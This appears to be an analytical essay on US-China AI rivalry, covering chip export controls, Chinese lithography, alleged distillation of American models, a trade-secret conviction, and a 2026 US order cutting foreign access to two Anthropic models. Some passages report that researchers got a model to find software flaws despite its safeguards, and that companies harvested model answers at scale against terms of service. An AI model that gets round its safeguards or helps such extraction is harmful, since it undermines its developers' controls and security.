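In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one. Go is an ancient Chinese board game that many Chinese regard as a test of strategic skill. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

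That July, two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google in China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment".

The timing only partly supports him. In July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its Internet Plus programme. The Obama White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016, and the Chinese plan resembles it in places. The planners also had economic reasons, and wanted the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by 2030.

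The authorities told Chinese media not to show Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo live, which suggests they did not want to use a national humiliation to rouse the public. Any alarm was therefore mostly among officials and experts, as it had been in the United States after Sputnik. The professors also had a reason to remember AlphaGo as a turning point, since the plan brought money to their field. AI was already one of the government's priorities, and AlphaGo probably moved it higher.

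### The chip controls

The United States cut off chip sales to individual Chinese companies before it restricted sales to the whole country. In April 2018 it cut off the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, which nearly went out of business before President Trump restored its supplies. In 2019 and 2020 the US government stopped Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, from buying American technology and then from having foreign factories make the chips it designed.

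The general controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department said it wanted to keep this technology out of Chinese weapons and military planning. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold back China's economy as well as its military.

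In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the rules to slightly weaker chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, said both rounds were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones that matter for military advantage. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) says a further round in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. According to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the department also blacklisted 140 more organisations and wanted to "further impair" China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI.

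The Biden administration published two more rules in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop other countries from passing the technology on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for chip factories to check whom they were supplying.

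Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and they repeatedly changed their policy on direct sales. In April 2025 they halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China, and three months later they allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* went further in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, a much stronger chip.

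The bureau's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), repeated Trump's claim that these chip sales to China would strengthen national security. National security had also been the official reason for refusing them. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who could buy from Nvidia would have less reason to help its Chinese rivals improve. The government also stood to gain money from a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, as described in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

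On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, saying it would require licences for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China too. Hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to such operations by then, according to an industry source in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

On 16 November the department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally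 repeals the Diffusion Rule. The department said it wanted to stop remote computing from undermining the existing restrictions. It also had a political reason to act, as *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes officials as scrambling to look tough after reports that they had ignored chip smuggling.

The threshold is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take about five months on 750 chips of that class. V3 had 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the next flagship from the Beijing developer Z.AI is to have about 3 trillion. Developers could therefore still train smaller models under the threshold, but training a new flagship would be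 very slow.

### What China has built

The Chinese government has paid for much of the country's chip industry through national investment funds. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that the third fund has given priority to chipmaking equipment because lithography is still China's greatest weakness.

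Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make most chips and, if they expose each layer several times, some advanced ones. The makers of the best AI chips use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

Huawei designs AI chips and backs companies that make chipmaking equipment. In August 2023 it surprised American officials with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone containing an advanced chip made in China. CSIS points out that the factory used DUV machines bought from ASML before the restrictions, so the chip was not evidence that China could make the equipment itself.

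In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with former ASML engineers on the team. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which summarises the investigation, says the machine was finished in early 2025 and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. Its builders were still struggling to match the precision of Western suppliers' optics. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

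Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and generating the light is an early step. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 but took until 2019 to reach commercial chips. A follower may be quicker because it knows the method works, as Soviet engineers knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible. Even a 2030 date would surprise many specialists. ASML's chief executive had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

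China is further along with DUV machines. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, Potkin reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun to produce them. It planned to make about five that year and twenty in 2027. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's, but would give Chinese factories a fallback if the West cut off more equipment.

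China has also restricted exports. In December 2024, after the United States tightened its controls that month, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*, but then extended the suspension.

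### Delays at Chinese AI companies

By late 2026 Chinese AI companies were reporting delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.AI missed the planned November release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source blamed this partly on American measures against distillation and thought the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which trains its models on rented chips and prefers foreign data centres, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Tencent had also announced a delay to its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

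The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so it can hardly explain why Z.AI missed its date. Moonshot's figure is a worst-case estimate. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Commerce Department told existing suppliers on 1 December that they had until 17 February 2027 to get permission and that it would judge each request separately. The rule could still remove a lot of computing power. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027.

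Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects American models to pull further ahead for now, but he also expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Moonshot already plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors.

### Whether denial caused the drive

China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. CSIS notes that a national science plan published in 2006 identified lithography as a strategic technology. In 2015 the government set a goal of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025. In April 2016 Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger.

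Work that seems to be a response to an export restriction may have begun before it. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. The following year China took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors. China could not have designed the processor and built the machine in little more than a year, so the project must have begun before the restriction.

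The 2022 controls therefore did not cause China's drive for self-reliance, but fear of being denied technology may have. Western governments had limited what China could buy since CoCom, and any Chinese official planning for the long term could expect the limits to continue.

There is better evidence that refusals sped up China's efforts. StratNews Global reports that the EUV prototype came out of a six-year effort, which puts its start around 2019. That was three years before the general controls, but in the same year the United States blacklisted Huawei and the Dutch government, under American pressure, held up ASML's first EUV sale to China. The second investment fund also dates from 2019.

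Cutting off imports also gives domestic suppliers customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese machine costs 100 to do a job that an imported one does for 60, and that its cost falls by 15 per cent each time the total number made doubles. The Chinese manufacturer has to reach about nine times its initial output to compete. While factories can import, nobody will buy the early machines. A ban creates those buyers, but if it also cuts off foreign parts and raises the initial cost to 150, the manufacturer has to reach about fifty times its initial output, which takes much longer.

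Réka Juhász studied the helpful half of this effect in a 2018 article on the Napoleonic Wars. Napoleon tried to close Europe to British goods, but smugglers found new routes, so northern France lost much of its access to British cotton yarn while the south was less affected. Juhász compared the growth of mechanical spinning in districts where trade with Britain had become much harder with its growth where trade had changed little. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disruption raised a district's spinning capacity per person by about as much as the average district had at the end of the blockade. The districts that had lost the most trade were still ahead decades later.

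The Napoleonic blockade kept out British yarn, but French firms already knew how to build spinning machines. The American controls withhold chipmaking machines as well as chips. Juhász's result therefore applies better to older chipmaking equipment, which Chinese firms can nearly make already, than to EUV machines. Glitz and Meyersson found a similar limit in East Germany, where stolen information helped most in industries already close to the West German level.

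China has also restricted supply. In 2010 it produced nearly all the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent. In a 2025 working paper, Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger, Jan Schymik and Gede Virananda worked out how much each industry relied on rare earths and used a language model to identify the relevant patents. They found that after the cut, innovation and exports rose outside China in the industries that relied on rare earths most. Much of this innovation was in using rare earths more efficiently. Chinese AI developers have responded similarly to scarce chips, by finding cheaper ways to train models.

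Evidence from companies is less encouraging for China. Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. In fields where they had separated more, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that when export controls hit Chinese firms, the shares of those firms' American suppliers fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, a combined loss of some $130 billion. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, which gave even those customers a reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

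Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. The company still spent slightly more on research than in 2020, so research spending rose from 16 to 22 per cent of revenue. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

None of these company figures isolates the effect of denial, because Washington tends to blacklist firms that are already doing well and Beijing then subsidises them. More patents may not mean more invention, because Chinese authorities have long rewarded companies for filing them.

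Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) says it is unclear whether the controls have given the United States more time or hastened Chinese independence. They may have done both, because Chinese AI companies are short of computing power now, and that shortage brings money and customers to Chinese chipmakers whose best products are still years away.

### Pride in Huawei and DeepSeek

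Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in charge of the controls, was visiting China. CSIS believes Huawei timed the launch for her visit. Chinese internet users made mock advertisements with Raimondo as the phone's ambassador. In the first six weeks of 2024, Huawei's phone sales in China were 64 per cent higher than a year earlier and Apple's were 24 per cent lower, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. The sales are stronger evidence of pride than the mock advertisements, but the sanctions had kept Huawei short of good phones for three years, so some buyers may have been loyal customers who had been waiting for a new model.

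DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. It performed about as well as the best publicly available American model and reportedly cost far less to develop. The producer of a popular Chinese video game said it could affect the nation's destiny, and in February Xi invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading businessmen. CSIS sees the release date as a message that China's chip industry could manage without America. That interpretation is doubtful, since DeepSeek had openly said that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on Nvidia chips.

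Liang's own motives are easier to judge. In a July 2024 interview, he said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was, and that China could not remain a follower for ever. He said this before the company was famous abroad and before the government paid it much attention, so he had less to gain from sounding patriotic. His remarks suggest that he was driven by pride and ambition, but they do not show why the state supports the industry.

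The tests applied earlier to Apollo and the French bomb suggest different motives for different Chinese projects. The government kept its EUV project secret, and the company making DUV machines has no website, so both projects look more like insurance against being cut off than attempts to win admiration. Officials in Hangzhou, by contrast, publicised an electron-beam lithography machine named after a famous calligrapher, although such machines are too slow for mass production. CSIS explains that local governments use announcements like this to compete for Beijing's attention and money, so the officials may have been motivated by funding as much as by national pride.

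China's rejection of a useful substitute for the best American chips was another sign of pride. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. According to CSIS, by the autumn Beijing had barred technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington would have allowed them to buy.

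China turned down the chips even though they would have provided more computing power. Pride was one reason, but Chinese officials also claimed to fear hidden back doors in the chips, and every Nvidia chip that a company did not buy was a possible sale for Huawei. Companies seem to have cared less about pride. Moonshot preferred foreign data centres for as long as it could use them.

### American calls for a Manhattan Project

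In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report contained little evidence of this. Two months later DeepSeek's R1 model made the claim more convincing, and investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

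President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department has the more modest task of combining its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. The order did not make AGI a goal, and Congress would have to provide any new money.

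Companies that want fewer rules benefit from describing AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that without it the United States would lose to China. Abiri argues that moving faster cannot secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If the delays of late 2026 persist, they will weaken that argument.

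Other companies profit from the opposite policy. Nvidia wants to sell to China and says the controls only help Huawei, while American developers that compete with Chinese ones benefit when those rivals lack chips. An interest in a claim does not make it false or insincere, as with the senators who promoted the missile gap, but it is a reason for Congress to ask for evidence from people with no financial stake in the policy.

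### Whether the two countries are racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They find no public sign that it is trying to get there first, and much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States invented and spread almost the whole story of such a race. They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it repeatedly loosened the chip controls. The November 2026 rule, which came after they wrote, makes that last point less persuasive.

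Chinese policy documents mostly support them. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but no date for reaching AGI. Evidence for the contrary view comes more from companies' statements. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. A state could also secretly back such a project. Official vocabulary is becoming a poor guide to aims, as VOA, the US government's broadcaster, now uses "superintelligence" as its ordinary word for AI.

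The conditions of a crash programme from the 1940s help to separate two questions that the word "race" runs together.

| | Perceived gap | Thought feasible | Leader puts it first | Tolerates waste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, chipmaking machines | Yes, and real | Proven by ASML | Among Xi's highest priorities | Yes | Close to a crash programme |
| China, superintelligence | Yes, behind American firms | Some company heads think so | No public sign | No public sign | Competing companies |
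| United States, superintelligence | Fear of losing its lead | Many company heads think so | In speeches, but it also sold China chips | Companies do, the state much less | Private race with state encouragement |

CSIS describes huge sums going to overlapping projects in Chinese chipmaking, some of them technically hopeless, with little regard for efficiency. The case for such duplication is the same as it was for the Manhattan Project's pursuit of five methods of producing fissile material.

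A secret Chinese superintelligence programme would need a great many advanced chips, which China lacks. China's leading developers also release many of their models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do if they were racing in secret. Such a programme would seem more likely if the Chinese government made companies pool their chips in a single project or stop publishing their models.

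Rendall and colleagues warn that China, whatever its plans are today, may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. The Soviet Union reacted similarly to Truman's announcement of a hydrogen bomb.

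## 2024 to 2026: Copying AI models and losing access to them

Chip controls slow down a company that trains its own models, but the company can shorten the work by training on the answers of a competitor's model, a method called distillation. From early 2025, American developers accused Chinese ones of doing this, and the US government made the same accusation in September 2026. In June 2026, the government had also briefly cut off all foreigners, including those in allied countries, from two of the best American models. This strengthened the case in several countries for having their own models.

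### What a copied answer is worth

Developers teach a model to reason partly by having it attempt hard problems many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. A weak model fails almost every time, so it uses a lot of computing power to produce very few successes it can learn from. A stronger model can supply a good answer straight away.

Suppose a firm wants a worked solution to a difficult programming problem and can check solutions automatically. Each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to Gordon (2026), a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in June 2026. The table combines these prices with invented success rates.

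| | Stronger foreign model | Firm's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.50 | $0.035 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average attempts needed | 2 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a solution | $1 | $35 |
| Work for the firm's own chips | None | 10 million tokens |

The stronger model costs 14 times as much per token, but a solution from it costs one thirty-fifth as much. Letting the firm's own model practise would be cheaper if that model could solve the problem more than about 3.5 per cent of the time. Copying therefore saves the most money on skills in which the stronger model is far ahead. For a firm short of chips, the last row may matter more than the money.

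DeepSeek tested this on its own models in its paper on R1. One model with 32 billion parameters, which had practised on problems by itself, solved 47 per cent of the questions in an American mathematics competition. Another of the same size, trained on R1's answers, solved 73 per cent.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own chips for as long as they like. The owner of a closed model can raise the price or refuse service, but it cannot take back answers that a customer has saved. This makes each answer from a closed model more valuable, and a firm that expects to lose access has a reason to collect answers while it can. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

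Withholding a model completely creates a different incentive, which is to steal it. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that nobody in China could try Anthropic's Mythos, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. He thought the motive for theft had been weak until models began to offer an advantage in cyber operations.

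Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the copier still needs computing power to build a capable model that can learn from the answers. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the results cautiously. In a memo summarised by ASIS International, he wrote that the products appear to perform comparably to the original models on select benchmarks.

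A developer that trains on another model's answers can also copy only the abilities those answers show. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models, running without their safeguards, did so on about twenty of the flaws. US agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Fable 5's answers. If so, the gap is not surprising, because the public version of Fable 5 refuses most requests of this kind.

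### The accusations

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Shanghai company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic said the three companies targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and using software tools, which should be the most valuable to copy. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its requests to it within a day.

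Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, from April to June 2026, to operators linked to Alibaba. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at Fable 5's price, together they would have cost just under $3 million, whereas a training programme for a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and that they used it to save time and money and catch up with American models. They think the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

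All these numbers come from the companies making the complaint or from agencies that did not publish their evidence. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that favours a strong response, labels Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a stake beyond its own losses, because it supports chip controls. It argues that much of China's progress came from copying, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that the controls have failed.

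Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies list a dozen models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they do not say so.

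The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot had little time. It released the model on 16 July 2026, when Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but not for most of it.

The amount of text cannot show whether distillation was central to these companies' work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion. But DeepSeek's own test suggests that a small number of good answers can make a large difference at the end of training.

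The performance gap between the two countries doesn't clearly show how much copying has helped China either. On an SCSP index that combines more than 50 tests, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If copying had driven most of China's progress, the gap should have kept shrinking in 2025, when the alleged campaigns were growing. But the gap might have grown even more without them, and SCSP accepts that the index cannot separate copying from good engineering.

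### The Chinese record and the Chinese reply

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and government documents, and The Straits Times published the findings in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review is stronger evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models, because the Chinese researchers describe the practice themselves. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which it used to train a model made by Alibaba. Alibaba's researchers published similar work in 2025.

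The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they don't show that the six companies did it on the scale the agencies allege. The Shanghai team also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Stolen information seems to have displaced research in East Germany in a similar way.

Reuters found no instruction from Beijing to copy American models, but government policy encourages distillation in general because it produces small, cheap models that factories can use. Some developers had recently asked the industry ministry where the line was between ordinary use of a foreign model and organised collection of its answers. Their question suggests that the government was not directing the work, although officials may have known about it.

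An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry is right that distillation is common and usually lawful. Its comparison is weaker, because many Chinese developers publish models under licences that allow distillation,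 while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. American developers' complaints are still awkward, because they trained their own models on vast amounts of writing without asking the people who wrote it.

The Foreign Ministry's response was prouder. Its spokeswoman attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). On the day of the advisory, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Both governments were claiming credit for the same progress, so neither statement is good evidence of how the companies achieved it.

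### The engineer who took Google's files

No court has tested the distillation claims, but one has tried an insider theft case. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets. They later expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the crime of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts. The secrets described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, not the models themselves.

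Prosecutors described a largely commercial motive. In June 2022 a young Chinese company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, plus shares. By the following year he had founded his own company in China while still working for Google. He told potential investors that his team knew Google's system and only needed to copy and improve it.

Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China build computing facilities as good as any in the world. The application supported the espionage charges, but it is weak evidence of patriotism because he was asking the state for support. His lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could read them. The jury rejected that defence and found that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government,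 which could be true even if he mainly wanted to become rich.

The American chip controls cannot have prompted the theft, because Ding began taking files in May 2022, five months before the general controls. The controls may later have made his company more attractive to investors, since Chinese customers who could no longer buy the best chips had more reason to pay for expertise in making weaker ones work together.

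### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreigner from using either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company withdrew both models worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

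The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later said that officials had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called someone in the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is hard to see a commercial reason for the call.

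Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including an open-weight Chinese one, found the same flaws. If so, the directive denied foreigners very little. The tests come from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the directive, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them.

Other explanations have less support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relied on one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the subject. An Indian columnist in Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

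The official explanation best fits how the dispute ended. On 26 June the government let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers around the world regained access on 1 July. Before that, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. A filter for security questions would have done little to stop a Chinese company distilling the model's other skills. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, so officials may have wanted more than the filter.

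The use of an export control may be weak evidence of whom officials feared. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations says officials resort to legal contortions when they want to restrain a developer. An export control is quick and needs no new law. But it applies only to foreigners, so people abroad experienced this one as exclusion, even though it may have begun as a safety recall.

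### Whether the directive was worth its cost

The best argument for acting quickly is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Under the two rules Hoefer contrasts, a government could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, or only a model that gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere. The narrower rule spares companies and allies needless disruption, but officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late. In June, officials had hours to judge a model already on sale. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, which was a small sacrifice if the danger was real, and the filter was some improvement even if it was not.

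That argument supports a pause better than it supports this order. If officials thought Fable 5 unsafe, a short withdrawal for everyone would have been easier to explain to allies than a ban on foreigners. Allied governments also had no published criteria for judging when another ban might come. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods. However, Fable 5 was a service, so Anthropic could switch it off the same day.

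Critics also claim that the directive drove users to Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.AI released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the directive, advertising that anyone could download and run it. The city government of Rio de Janeiro followed with a model built on one of Alibaba's, and a Japanese developer promised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026.

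The announcements show companies seizing a marketing opportunity. Nobody can build such a model in a day, so the work must have begun well before the directive. The directive can also explain very little of the rise on OpenRouter, which took a year and a half. The figure was in print on the day Fable 5 returned. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* described widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models in December 2025. Price is a simpler explanation, since DeepSeek's model cost a fourteenth as much as Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who can easily switch, unlike a bank or a ministry with a long contract.

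The directive may have a slower effect. A bank or ministry that has built its work around one model cannot replace it in a week, but it can add a second supplier when it next signs a contract. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries facing a possible cutoff may turn to Chinese AI. A researcher could test this by comparing American developers' foreign and domestic customers over the following year, since the reason to distrust the supplier applied mainly to foreigners.

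The Peterson Institute, an American economic think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* that ad hoc controls could help China. But Woodward and Rogoyski also draw from the paper a warning that Chinese models are an imperfect safeguard, because Beijing could restrict the next generation. According to the same Business Standard column, Chinese officials had discussed export limits with the country's largest technology companies. Under such limits, other countries could still keep the models they had already downloaded.

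### What governments said and what they paid for

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In India, Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* said the order suggested that the United States now treated AI models themselves as strategic assets. Britain had particular reason for surprise because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Britain, France and Canada had been among the eighteen close allies that the Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule favoured, but the June directive gave them no preference.

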